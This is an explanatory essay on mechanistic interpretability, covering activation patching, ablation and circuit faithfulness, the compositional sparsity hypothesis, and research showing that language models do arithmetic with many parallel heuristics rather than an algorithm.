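# Many parallel heuristics in trained networks, and whether they count against compositional sparsity

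## What it means to take a trained network apart

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. Nobody writes down the method the network uses. Training adjusts the network's parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers, until its outputs fit the training examples, so researchers have to recover the method afterwards. Much of the field studies language models, which continue a text by predicting its next piece.

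Suppose a language model continues the text "226 − 68 =" with "158". *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) uses this problem as its running example. A machine could get it right in at least three ways.

A network could subtract by looking up each answer in a table with one entry per input. For whole numbers from 0 to 1,000, with no negative answers, the table needs 501,501 entries. Extending the range to 10,000 makes it about a hundred times longer.

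A network could subtract by running an algorithm, meaning a procedure that works across its whole domain and whose intermediate results feed later steps. The algorithm children learn at school goes column by column. To compute 226 − 68, they start with the units. Since 6 is less than 8, they borrow a ten and get 16 − 8 = 8. That leaves 1 in the tens column, which is less than 6, so they borrow a hundred and get 11 − 6 = 5. One hundred remains, so the answer is 158.

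Or it could add up the effects of many rough rules. Suppose one rule raises the score of every number from 150 to 180 when the answer falls somewhere in that range, another raises every number ending in 8 when the two operands end in 6 and 8, and a third raises every number from 140 to 160. Only 158 is raised by all three, so it gets the highest total. Each of these rules is a heuristic, meaning that it responds to a pattern in the input and raises the scores of some answers without determining the answer alone. A bag of heuristics is an unordered collection of heuristics whose contributions add up to select the answer.

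All three methods output 158, and a test with a few thousand problems might not distinguish them either. They differ in how they fail on problems that nobody has tried. A table fails wherever an entry is missing, and that failure doesn't help predict whether it will fail on a neighbouring problem. A column procedure with a faulty borrowing step fails only on problems that need a borrow, so anyone who has found the fault can list the failures in advance. A bag of heuristics should fail where the total for the right answer is barely higher than the totals for its rivals, and predicting those failures requires knowing the strength of each rule as well as its content. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, defines understanding a network as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs,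 or to reach some other practical goal with it.

### The parts of a transformer

Current language models are mostly transformers, which interpretability researchers usually describe in the terms of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or numbers. In Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that Meta released in 2024, every whole number from 0 to 1,000 is a single token, so "226 − 68 =" is four tokens. Because the network receives 226 as one symbol, a column method would first need some way to extract the digits.

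The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3 8B). Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them. Elhage and colleagues call the running vector at each position the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added. Layers are said to "read from" and "write to" this stream, and they pass information to one another only through it.

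Each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions: the answer has to appear after the "=" sign, so something must carry 226 and 68 over to that position. The feed-forward part of the layer, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on one position at a time. An MLP neuron reads a pattern in the running vector and writes a fixed vector, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires. With biases left out, the output of the whole MLP is

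a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ,

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i on this input and vᵢ is its fixed vector. Llama 3 8B has about 14,000 such neurons per layer.

After the last layer, the model uses the final vector to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Since the final vector is a sum, the logit of "158" is also a sum, apart from a rescaling step, with one term for each component that wrote to the stream. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer to measure effects in logits. If a component adds 2 to a logit, the token's probability may rise by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on what the other components have contributed.

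A transformer computes its logits by adding up contributions, whatever it has learned, so a lookup table and a column procedure inside one would both produce their answers as sums. The computation before that final sum could distinguish them. Each layer takes the output of earlier layers as input, so later steps can build on earlier ones, but the architecture does not guarantee that a trained network will do this.

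A circuit is the subset of a network's components that carries out a given task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the network as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the direct causal routes between them, so a circuit is a subgraph. Some definitions require the smallest such subset, but Heimersheim and Nanda point out that in practice researchers usually test only whether the components they found are enough to perform the task.

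### Patching, ablation and faithfulness

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value on another input, to see what the component causes. For the subtraction example, Nikankin and colleagues pair "226 − 68 =" with an unrelated problem such as "21 + 17 =". They run the model on the second problem and save its activations. Then they run it on the first, but overwrite one component, say a single attention head, with the saved value. If the probability of 158 falls, or that of 38 rises, the head matters to the difference between the two problems. Their measure averages the two relative changes:

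E = ½ · [ (P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158) ]

Here P is the probability without the patch and P\* is the probability with it. They repeat this for each head and each MLP layer at each position, and average the results over many prompts.

A patching result reflects only the differences between the two prompts. "226 − 68 =" and "21 + 17 =" differ in both operands and in the operator, so a head with a large effect might carry the 68 or the minus sign, and this pair cannot distinguish the two. Pairing "226 − 68 =" with "226 − 67 =" would narrow it down, because only the second operand differs. Patching does not detect a component that does the same job on both prompts, such as registering that a number should come next.

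The direction of the patch matters too. Copying activations from "21 + 17 =" into "226 − 68 =" shows which activations are necessary to keep the right answer. Copying the other way shows which are sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the asymmetry with logic gates. If component C works only when A and B both do, spoiling either one breaks C, but restoring only one of them in a spoiled run does not repair it. If C needs just one of the two, spoiling only one leaves C working, and restoring either one repairs it.

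A bag of heuristics is closer to the second case, which makes it easy to miss. Suppose a model's answer, 158, leads its nearest rival by 5 logits, and one neuron supplies 1 of them. Without that neuron the model still answers 158, so an experimenter who counts only right and wrong answers will conclude that the neuron doesn't matter. Backup components make contributions even harder to detect, because some heads that are normally inactive on a task take over when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of what was lost.

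A patched network may also no longer behave like the network one wanted to study. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that interventions often produce internal states that never arise on ordinary inputs. Its simplest proof uses a disc of radius r that contains all the natural states. Combining the first coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the second coordinate of its topmost point gives a state at distance r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. Such states can activate pathways that are dormant in normal use, so an experiment can seem to confirm a mechanism that the network doesn't ordinarily use. They can also be harmless, if later layers ignore the change. The paper's harmful examples are synthetic, and it is hard to say how often real patching studies encounter the problem.

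Ablation is less specific than patching. It removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to its average, and measures the effect. One reason to prefer averages is that zero has no special meaning inside a network. Nikankin and colleagues average over all their arithmetic prompts when they test a circuit, so an ablated head still supplies whatever those prompts have in common and loses only what is particular to 226 − 68. If the answer then changes, it depended on something in that head, but a well-chosen patch is needed to identify what.

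Ablating everything outside a proposed circuit gives its faithfulness, the share of the full model's behaviour that the circuit reproduces alone. The version that Nikankin and colleagues use is

F(c) = (N(c) − N(∅)) / (N(M) − N(∅)).

N is the logit of the correct answer divided by the largest logit. It is measured with only the circuit c intact, with nothing intact (∅), and with the full model M, where it equals 1 because the test includes only problems the model gets right. In an invented example, if N is 0.4 with every component averaged out and 0.94 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is (0.94 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.9.

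Faithfulness scores partly reflect researchers' choices, so a score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean that a circuit explains nine tenths of the behavior being studied. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that small changes in the ablation method can shift these scores considerably. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), swapping in equivalent examples of the same task can also yield a substantially different circuit.

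A high score also doesn't mean that the circuit contains only one mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, and searched Llama 3.1 8B for a single circuit covering both. This circuit scored 0.92 on addition, the same as a circuit found on addition alone, and 0.70 on the box questions. The addition-only circuit scored −0.17 on the box questions, which is worse than ablating everything. The mixed circuit apparently contained two mechanisms, but its scores alone didn't show this. A circuit for subtraction could likewise combine a table for small numbers with a procedure for large ones.

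One model can also contain several faithful circuits for one task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied how GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". It found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that each rank the right name above the other every time with all other connections set to zero. The two share 96 connections, or 4.1% of their combined total. Removing either one leaves the rest of the model at about 46% accuracy, so both seem to matter. A faithful circuit is therefore one workable account of how the model does the task, and calling it "the" mechanism requires further argument.

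Researchers usually measure faithfulness by removing all the supposedly unneeded parts together, which can hide two parts that cancel each other out. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) propose a stricter test, in which removing any combination of the unneeded parts must leave the output unchanged. More generally, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) counts evidence for a circuit as strong when several interventions give consistent results: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and these results hold on new examples.

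### The comparison with a compiled program

All of these methods depend on the network having parts worth finding. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) gives the classic explanation of why, comparing mechanistic interpretability to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, the machine instructions that remain once the readable source code is gone. The parameters correspond to the compiled program, the architecture to the processor that runs it, the activations to the computer's memory, and a single neuron, or a direction in activation space, to a variable.

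A prompt of only 20 tokens, from a vocabulary of about 128,000 like Llama 3's, can take more than 10¹⁰⁰ forms, so nobody can understand a network by going through its inputs one by one. A programmer studying an unknown program has the same problem, but can still understand it because the code is a finite description of what the program does on every input. A network's parameters are also a finite description of what the network does on every input.

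Reading the code, however, requires knowing what the variables stand for. The line "y = x + 5" means little to someone who doesn't know what x and y are, and a reverse engineer has to divide the memory into variables before the instructions make sense. Olah concludes that breaking a network's activations into independently understandable parts "seems essential" to reverse engineering the network. Interpretability of this kind therefore depends on the assumption under discussion here, that a network has simpler parts into which it can be split.

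The comparison with programs is weakest on authorship. Programs have tidy memory partly because people wrote them and wanted to understand them, but nobody arranged a network's parameters to be understood. Olah adds that tidy layouts also suit the hardware, and suggests that the arithmetic inside a layer may likewise favour neurons with one meaning each. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and Sharkey and colleagues report a similar problem with attention heads and whole layers. The useful parts, if there are any, may therefore cut across neurons, heads and layers. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* that correct descriptions of badly chosen parts will not add up to an explanation of the whole. Braun and colleagues explicitly assume that a network does not use all of its mechanisms equally on every input, because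 otherwise nobody could separate it into functional units.

The theory of deep learning gives one reason to expect simple parts. *Position: A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* (2025) defends the compositional sparsity hypothesis, roughly that the functions deep networks learn consist of parts that each depend on only a few inputs. Gauderis and colleagues use the same principle to justify looking for simple parts. Other researchers have described networks that seem to work by large numbers of separate rules, or by storing rare cases one at a time. A bag of heuristics has simple parts, but there may be thousands of them, with no sequence of steps to follow. Do such networks refute the hypothesis, and does the answer depend on whether the hypothesis is about the tasks, about what training builds inside the network, or about what a person can hope to read there?

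## What the compositional sparsity hypothesis claims

In *Position*, Danhofer, D'Ascenzo, Dubach and Poggio call a function of d inputs compositionally sparse if it is a composition of at most polynomially many (in d) constituent functions, each depending on a small constant number of variables. The number of constituent functions therefore stays below some fixed power of d, such as d² or d³, rather than doubling with each added input, and the number of variables each one depends on does not grow with d.

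They draw such a function as a directed acyclic graph, a set of points joined by arrows that never lead back to where they started. The inputs are at one end and the output is at the other. Each point in between is a constituent function, with arrows coming in from the inputs or earlier results it uses. Their example has five inputs and no point with more than three incoming arrows. Poggio (2025), in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, gives a simpler example, the product of eight numbers taken in pairs, ((x₁x₂)(x₃x₄))((x₅x₆)(x₇x₈)). This takes seven multiplications on three levels, each with two inputs. In general, the product of d numbers takes d − 1 multiplications.

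### Adding numbers digit by digit

Take the sum of two numbers from 000 to 999. A lookup table for this has 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 entries.

The alternative is a chain of three digit adders, one per column. A digit adder reads one digit from each number and the carry from the column to its right. It adds the three, writes the last digit of the total, and sends a carry of 1 to the next column if the total is 10 or more. For 347 + 285, the units adder gets 7 + 5 + 0 = 12, so it writes 2 and carries 1. The tens adder gets 4 + 8 + 1 = 13, so it writes 3 and carries 1. The hundreds adder gets 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, so the answer is 632. With ten possible values for each digit and two for the carry, each adder has 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases, and the three together have 600.

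The gap widens quickly with longer numbers. For n digits, the adders have 200n cases and the table has 10^(2n) entries, so at ten digits the adders have 2,000 cases and the table has 10²⁰ entries. In the definition's terms, there are d = 2n input digits and two constituent functions per column (one for the digit, one for the carry), each of which takes at most three variables.

The three adders are also identical, so one table of 200 cases could serve every column. The definition doesn't take this reuse into account, but a learner could gain a lot from it. A thousand random addition problems would fill in only 0.1% of the full table of a million pairs, but they will almost certainly include all 200 cases, so a learner that treats the columns alike could learn the whole task from them.

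### What the definition excludes

Most functions are not compositionally sparse. There are about 10^315,653 functions that take 20 binary inputs and give a binary output. Graphs with 20³ = 8,000 two-input parts can compute at most about 10^72,100 of them. Nearly all the rest have outputs that look like coin flips, with no pattern that a composition could use.

Taken literally, the definition would admit every continuous function of real numbers. Kolmogorov proved in 1957 that every continuous function of d variables is a composition of additions and continuous functions of one variable, and the number of pieces grows only like d². *Explicit Construction of Approximate Kolmogorov Superpositions with C2 Smoothness* (2025) cites Vitushkin's result that some smooth functions of d variables cannot be written as compositions of equally smooth functions of fewer variables. So the hypothesis excludes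 some continuous functions only if the parts must be reasonably smooth. Poggio and Fraser (2024), in *Compositional Sparsity of Learnable Functions*, accordingly assume constituent functions with bounded derivatives when they estimate how large a network has to be.

### Why every efficiently computable function qualifies

The theory's central theorem is that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse. In computer science, a function is efficiently computable if a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes one cell of a long tape at a time, can compute it in a number of steps polynomial in the length of the input.

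The proof turns the machine's run of T steps into a graph. Each row of a table records the whole tape after one step, along with the machine's position and internal state. The machine can visit at most about T cells in T steps, so the table has roughly T² entries. Because the machine moves by at most one cell per step, each entry depends only on the same cell and its two neighbours in the row above. One fixed rule therefore computes every entry from three others, and a handful of logic gates can carry it out. If T is polynomial in the length of the input, so is the number of gates.

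*Position* uses a smaller version of this construction, with on the order of T log T gates, some of which may have many inputs. A gate with k inputs then becomes a tree of k − 1 two-input gates. For example, an AND of 12 inputs becomes 11 two-input ANDs on four levels. Since k is at most polynomial, the circuit stays polynomial in size, and it is now a graph in which each node takes two inputs.

In the 2025 paper, Poggio then replaces each gate with a few artificial neurons. For example, a single ReLU neuron can compute the AND of two bits x and y as max(0, x + y − 1). Connecting the neurons in the same way as the gates gives a deep network of polynomial size that computes the same function as the circuit. For real-valued functions, the argument works at any chosen precision, but higher precision requires a larger circuit.

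This proof shows that a graph exists, but the graph may be very odd. Most of its nodes record the contents of a tape cell at some moment. For addition, the proof could start from a machine that carries digits column by column, but it would work equally well with a roundabout machine, as long as it is fast enough.

Poggio (2025), in *On efficiently computable functions, deep networks and sparse compositionality*, admitted that some earlier statements of the theory "may have been imprecise" and restated them with proofs. In the current statement, from Poggio (2026), *A Perspective*, the definition requires a graph of fixed depth, but the theorem gives graphs whose depth grows polynomially. If the depth stayed fixed as inputs were added, the definition would be far too narrow. With five levels and three inputs per part, for example, the output could depend on at most 3⁵ = 243 inputs, which rules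 out even the sum of a thousand numbers. The proof supports the version with growing depth, which is presumably the intended one.

### What few-input parts buy

The theorem offers a way around the curse of dimensionality, the tendency of learning problems to become exponentially harder as inputs are added. *Position* states that approximating a compositionally sparse function to accuracy ε takes on the order of ε^(−d) parameters in a shallow network, which has one hidden layer, and on the order of d·ε^(−2) in a deep network whose connections follow the function's graph.

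Intuitively, determining a function of limited steepness to within ε requires its values on a grid of points spaced roughly ε apart. A function of one variable needs about 1/ε points, a function of two needs (1/ε)², and a function of d needs (1/ε)^d. With eight inputs and ε = 0.1, the whole function needs about 100 million points, while seven parts with two variables each need about 100 points per part, or 700 in all. Both totals leave out constant factors. For 1,000 inputs at the same accuracy, Poggio's 2026 memo estimates that about 10^1000 parameters are needed without composition.

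The exponent 2 applies to graphs whose parts each take two inputs. Poggio and Fraser give the general formula, in which a part v with d_v inputs needs ε^(−d_v/s_v) parameters. Here s_v is the part's smoothness, roughly the number of bounded derivatives it has. A three-input part with s_v = 1 needs ε^(−3) parameters, so at ε = 0.1 it needs ten times as many as an equally smooth two-input part.

The size that shallow networks need is a worst case over many functions, and some compositionally sparse functions are easy for them. For example, a single linear layer adds up d numbers exactly. Deep compositions also have a drawback, because errors in early parts pass through later ones. If each of L levels can magnify an error by a factor of K, the final error can reach L·K^(L−1) times the error of one part. With ten levels and K = 2, that is 5,120 times, so each part has to be far more accurate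 than the whole.

Similar savings apply to the amount of training data. For functions of 100 variables whose slopes are bounded, cutting the squared error tenfold takes about 10⁵¹ times as many examples under the classical theory. If the function consists of equally smooth parts that depend on two variables each, 100 times as many examples are enough, according to earlier analyses. Those analyses required fewer parameters than examples, unlike the way people train large networks. *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (Huang, Rosasco and colleagues, 2026) removes that restriction by limiting the size of the weights instead of their number. The guaranteed rates are slower, but they still depend mainly on how many variables each part takes as input. The guarantee applies to the network that fits the training data best within the limit, and it does not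 establish whether ordinary training finds that network.

### Three claims under one name

People who invoke compositional sparsity may have any of three claims in mind.

The claim about targets is that the functions worth learning are compositionally sparse because they are efficiently computable. The claim about learned networks is that training finds an effective program of simple parts inside the network, beyond the structure that comes from the architecture. The claim about readability is that those parts are few, reused and clear enough for a person to read.

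Each claim can hold while the next one fails. Three-digit addition is built from small parts, but a network that memorized all million sums would contain no digit adders, so the claim about targets would hold and the claim about learned networks would fail. Another network might have learned a real procedure that nobody could read, because its steps are spread over 10,000 parts that match no concept anyone has a word for.

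The theorem bears directly only on the claim about targets, and it supports that claim only if the functions worth learning are efficiently computable. This is obvious for arithmetic or the legality of a chess move, but for vision or weather it is an empirical conjecture. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) offers one reason to believe it, which is that physical processes often build large structures out of local interactions, one scale at a time. *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) questions whether the averages that statisticians want to predict have this structure. Even Poggio's 2026 memo, which treats language and abstract reasoning as natural candidates for efficient computation, leaves open whether emotions, drives and the regulation of the body are too.

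### What the theorem covers in advance

A trained network's forward pass, the computation of its output from its input, is efficiently computable. A neuron that takes 4,000 inputs performs 4,000 multiplications and about as many additions, each on two numbers. Poggio and Fraser point out that a fully connected network is not sparse if each neuron counts as a single constituent function, since some neurons take all d inputs. Splitting the neurons into two-number operations removes this problem.

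The theorem therefore applies to a network whether it has learned a column procedure, a bag of heuristics or a memorized table. Poggio accepts this in the 2026 memo, writing that any function an AI model computes has a compositionally sparse representation, "even if that structure is not explicit" in the trained network. So finding heuristics inside a model doesn't refute the theorem, but the theorem also isn't evidence that the model has learned digit adders.

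The definition also concerns growth with d. In a footnote, Poggio and Fraser explain that it presupposes a sequence of functions with ever more inputs, such as detecting a car in larger and larger images. For a single function of six digits, d is fixed at 6, so one constituent function that reads all six digits technically satisfies the definition. No single network of fixed input size can therefore violate it, and a network that adds three-digit numbers doesn't count against the claim about targets, however messy it is. Relevant evidence would have to show whether the number of parts grows by about 200 cases per digit as the numbers get longer, like the adders, or a hundredfold per digit, like the table.

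### Deep learning as program synthesis

The claim about learned networks goes well beyond the theorem. Many interpretability researchers and people at AI companies hold its strongest version, that deep learning succeeds because it is a form of program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that fits given examples. A program here is a solution composed of simple pieces that each operate on few inputs.

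The hypothesis resembles the definition of a compositionally sparse function, but it adds that the trained network contains the pieces and that training put them there. Every network is a composition of layers, even one with random weights, so defenders of the program synthesis view exclude this structure from their claim. They compare the architecture to a programmable chip, whose components can form many different circuits, and their hypothesis is about the circuit that training configures.

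The ideal behind the view is Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction from the 1960s. It considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. No computer can run it, because the search never ends. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly nudges the parameters in whatever direction reduces the error. According to the program synthesis view, it somehow reaches similar results with a feasible amount of computation.

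The most direct support comes from networks that researchers have reverse-engineered. The standard examples are small networks that learned modular addition and InceptionV1, an image classifier. In 2020 Olah and colleagues traced how InceptionV1's car detector draws on detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies, which in turn draw on detectors for simpler shapes. Many later detectors share the same edge detectors. We would expect this if all three claims were true, but InceptionV1 is only one network, and its architecture already restricts each neuron in the early layers to a small patch of the image.

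Other evidence supports the hypothesis indirectly. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that an image classifier that does well on new photographs can also memorize a training set with random labels. So the same architecture and training method produce a general solution when the data have structure and a lookup table when they don't. On the program synthesis view, training finds the short program if there is one. Separately trained networks also tend to develop similar internal representations, as if training had found the same program each time.

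These observations fit the hypothesis, but they also fit other explanations. A large set of overlapping heuristics would also do better on real labels than on random ones, because real labels have regularities that heuristics can exploit. Two networks trained on similar data could converge on the same heuristics. Defenders of the hypothesis concede that few networks have been cleanly decoded, and they attribute this to tools that analyze networks at the wrong level.

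The view also doesn't define exactly what it means by the program a network has learned. A memorized table and an adding procedure can compute the same function, so the program must be something in the network's parameters. But parameters vary continuously, so a network that clearly runs one program can be changed gradually into a network that clearly runs another, with no obvious point at which the program changes. Unlike the theorem about targets, the claim about learned networks still has no precise terms or proof, which makes it hard to say what would refute it.

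Poggio's 2026 memo offers a testable prediction that the MLP layers of a transformer are close to sparse. After some reordering, each row and column of their weight matrices should need only about k nonzero entries, where k is the number of variables a constituent function takes as input. If so, one could delete most of the weights with little loss. This prediction doesn't follow from the theorem, although the memo presents it as a consequence. A dense layer is efficiently computable too, and the theorem guarantees only that some sparse network computes the same function. A failed prediction would therefore count against the claim about learned networks but not against the theorem.

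### What remains open

A function built from small parts is not necessarily learnable. *Position* cites a 1986 result by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali: if one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, then no efficient method can learn every function that a polynomial-size circuit computes. Modern cryptography relies on the assumption that they do exist. A scrambling routine with a secret key runs quickly, so it is compositionally sparse, but someone who sees only its inputs and outputs cannot feasibly predict the next output. One passage in the 2026 memo argues that gradient-based training escapes the curse of dimensionality because the number of parameters is not exponential. The scrambling routine is a problem for that argument because it also needs few parameters.

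Real tasks are presumably easier to learn than ciphers, and *Position* describes two possible reasons. The first is that some functions have a staircase structure. If the inputs are +1 or −1, then each term in x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ extends the one before, so a learner can discover x₁ first and build on it. The product x₁x₂x₃ alone has no simpler terms to start from. The second is that training data may contain the intermediate results. Any efficiently computable function becomes learnable if there is a training set for each of its constituent functions, which for addition would mean examples of single columns with their carries. Text with step-by-step reasoning can supply this kind of data, though it is unknown how much a learner needs.

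*Position* also leaves open whether gradient descent finds the parts without such help. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) states that "Existence is not emergence" and reports that compositional solutions appeared only within a narrow range of depths and connection patterns. On its blog, the Poggio Lab now treats the success of training under a second principle, genericity, which it keeps separate from compositional sparsity.

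Experiments on artificial tasks provide some encouraging evidence. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) trained a network on 32 tasks built from functions that test whether a few chosen bits contain an odd number of ones. The tasks combine these functions with NAND, an operation that gives 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. The network was given the bits, a label for the task and the right answer, but never the intermediate results. On one task its error stalled at almost exactly half a bit, as expected if it had learned one of two parts, since the answer is certain when the known part is 0 and equally likely to be 0 or 1 when that part is 1. The error then collapsed when the network learned the other part, which other tasks also used. So a network can learn hidden parts one at a time, at least when the tasks are designed to contain such parts and several tasks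 need them.

Finally, a function usually has many decompositions, and *Position* asks which one a network learns and why. Input–output data may not be enough to determine this, even in principle. For this reason, *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction* (2026) uses the true graph only as a reference and does not require a learner to recover it. Addition has several graphs too. One can work through the columns from right to left, find all the carries first and then fill in the digits, or convert both numbers to binary, add them and convert back. A researcher who looks for right-to-left carries in a language model and finds none has ruled out only one of these methods, and the model may be using another.

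## Arithmetic by many simple rules in language models

Nikankin and colleagues studied how four language models add, subtract, multiply and divide. They concluded that all four rely on a bag of heuristics rather than an algorithm or a lookup table.

### From rough rules to an exact answer

An exact definition of a bag of heuristics starts from the way a transformer scores its answers. The model compares the final vector with one that stands for each token, and since the final vector is a sum, the logit of a token t splits up neuron by neuron, as Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*:

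logit(t) = a₁s₁(t) + a₂s₂(t) + … + aₙsₙ(t) + r(t)

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i on the input, sᵢ(t) is the score of token t in that neuron's output vector, and r(t) is the contribution of the attention heads and the original token vector. If a neuron has activation 2 and its output vector gives the token 158 a score of 0.3, it adds 0.6 to the logit of 158. The scores sᵢ(t) are the same for every input. The formula leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalization, but Geva and colleagues checked that their findings hold with it.

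Every transformer satisfies this formula, so a bag of heuristics must meet further conditions. Each activation must depend on a simple pattern that many inputs share, each neuron must raise the totals of many answers, and no heuristic may need the result of another. In a lookup table, a neuron would fire only for 226 − 68 and raise only the total for 158. In a column algorithm, the neurons for the tens digit would need the result of borrowing in the units column. An error in that borrowing would spoil the later digits, whereas removing one heuristic from a bag only lowers some totals.

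The earlier illustration used two ranges and a last digit to identify 158, but rules can also use remainders. For example, 158 is the only number from 150 to 180 that ends in 8 and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The other two numbers in that range that end in 8 are 168 and 178, which leave remainders of 0 and 1.

Forty-seven such rules are enough to identify any answer from 0 to 1,000, whereas the subtraction table has 501,501 entries. Ten rules cover the possible last digits, three cover the possible remainders on division by 3, and 34 cover ranges of up to 30 consecutive numbers. The combination of last digit and remainder repeats only every 30 numbers, so no two numbers in the same range share both.

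These rules simplify the task less than they seem to, because they describe the answer and the network receives only the operands. A neuron that fires when the answer ends in 8 has to recognize ten pairs of final digits, such as 6 and 8 or 9 and 1. The network therefore does some of the subtraction when it determines which rules apply.

### Finding the neurons that write the answer

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, and two older open models, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J, without giving them extra training in arithmetic. Each prompt had the same four-token form as "226 − 68 =". Operands ranged from 0 to 300, and the answer had to be a single token. For each operator, they used 100 problems to find the circuit and 100 to test it, all of which the model had answered correctly. Most of the detailed results are for Llama 3 8B.

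Patching showed that few attention heads matter. Three of them are used for all four operators: one copies the first number to the final position, one the operator, and one the second number. Blocking what earlier heads had moved to each of these tokens made no difference, so each head carries information only about its own token. Information about both numbers is first present at the same position about halfway through the network, which leaves roughly 16 layers for the calculation.

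A second test identified the same layers. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read the answer from the model's internal vectors, and these were accurate only at the final position, from layer 16 onwards. Almost every component of the circuit from that layer on is an MLP, so the MLPs must be writing the answer into those vectors.

The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 across the four operators. Six attention heads were enough for addition, subtraction or division, but multiplication needed 20 and reached a faithfulness of only 0.90.

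In the later MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for high faithfulness when the researchers replaced the rest with their average activations. That comes to 3,200 neurons for each operator. Two operators' sets overlap by 54% on average (neurons in both sets divided by neurons in either), so the researchers treated each of the four operators as having its own circuit.

The number of neurons is evidence against a lookup table. Llama 3 8B correctly adds 97% of the 90,601 ordered pairs of integers from 0 to 300, but if each of the 3,200 neurons stored one sum, they would cover less than 4% of the pairs.

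### Matching neurons to rules

Nikankin and colleagues call some of these neurons direct heuristics. These neurons respond to a pattern in both operands and make answers that fit it more likely. For example, a neuron in layer 24 fires on subtraction problems with results between 150 and 180, and makes numbers in that range more likely. Another, in layer 30, fires when the two operands are equal and makes 0 more likely.

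Other neurons are indirect heuristics, which respond to one operand and often write information for later layers instead of an answer. One addition neuron in layer 16 fires mainly when the first operand is small. The tokens it promotes most include 922, 169 and 322, which have no obvious connection to that pattern.

Indirect heuristics don't fit "unordered" very well. If a neuron in layer 16 supplies a feature that a neuron in layer 24 uses, the second depends on the first. The first MLP layer seems to supply features in a similar way, with neurons that fire for numbers above 100 or numbers ending in 8. These dependencies form a shorter chain than a series of borrows, but only the final adding up is unordered.

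To classify the neurons, the researchers looked at plots of their activations and drew up a list of rule types:

- an operand or the answer lies in a certain range;
- an operand or the answer leaves a certain remainder;
- an operand or the answer has certain digits in certain places;
- the two operands are equal;
- the answer belongs to a small set of unrelated numbers (for division only).

A program then compared every neuron with every rule. For example, the rule "the answer is between 150 and 180" covers 4,216 subtraction problems with operands up to 300. To test a neuron against this rule, the program took the 4,216 problems on which the neuron was most active and counted how many the rule covered. The neuron matched if the rule covered at least 60% of them, or 2,530 problems. For direct heuristics, the program first multiplied the neuron's activation by the score that its output vector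 gives the right answer, so the neuron had to both activate and raise the right answer's score.

By this measure, 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operator implement at least one rule. The researchers saw no clear pattern in the rest.

The 91% depends on a fairly generous test. A neuron can match a rule even if 40% of the problems that activate it most strongly don't fit the rule. Broad rules are also easier to match than narrow ones. "The first number is even" covers half of all problems, so about half of the top problems for a neuron with random activations would fit it. The program tries hundreds of rules on each neuron, including 249 about remainders. Nikankin and colleagues had no correct labels to check against, so they chose the threshold by estimating false matches and missed matches by hand.

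### Removing the rules

The ablation experiments are better evidence, because they test whether the labels predict what the neurons do. In the first, Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons of one heuristic at a time to zero. They then tested the model on 200 problems it had previously solved, 100 that the heuristic covers and 100 that it doesn't.

Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95% on the covered problems, and generally by less on the others. The model therefore still solved about two thirds of the covered problems after losing a whole heuristic. This makes sense if several other rules also support the right answer, but would be surprising if later steps needed the heuristic. Another reason the researchers give is that some neurons fail to fire on problems their rule covers.

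In the second experiment, they worked out which heuristics should apply to a given problem. For 226 − 68, these would include "the first number is even" and "the answer is between 150 and 180". They then compared removing the neurons that best matched those heuristics with removing the same number of neurons from heuristics that don't apply. Accuracy fell much further when they removed the matching neurons, and the difference was especially large in Llama 3 70B.

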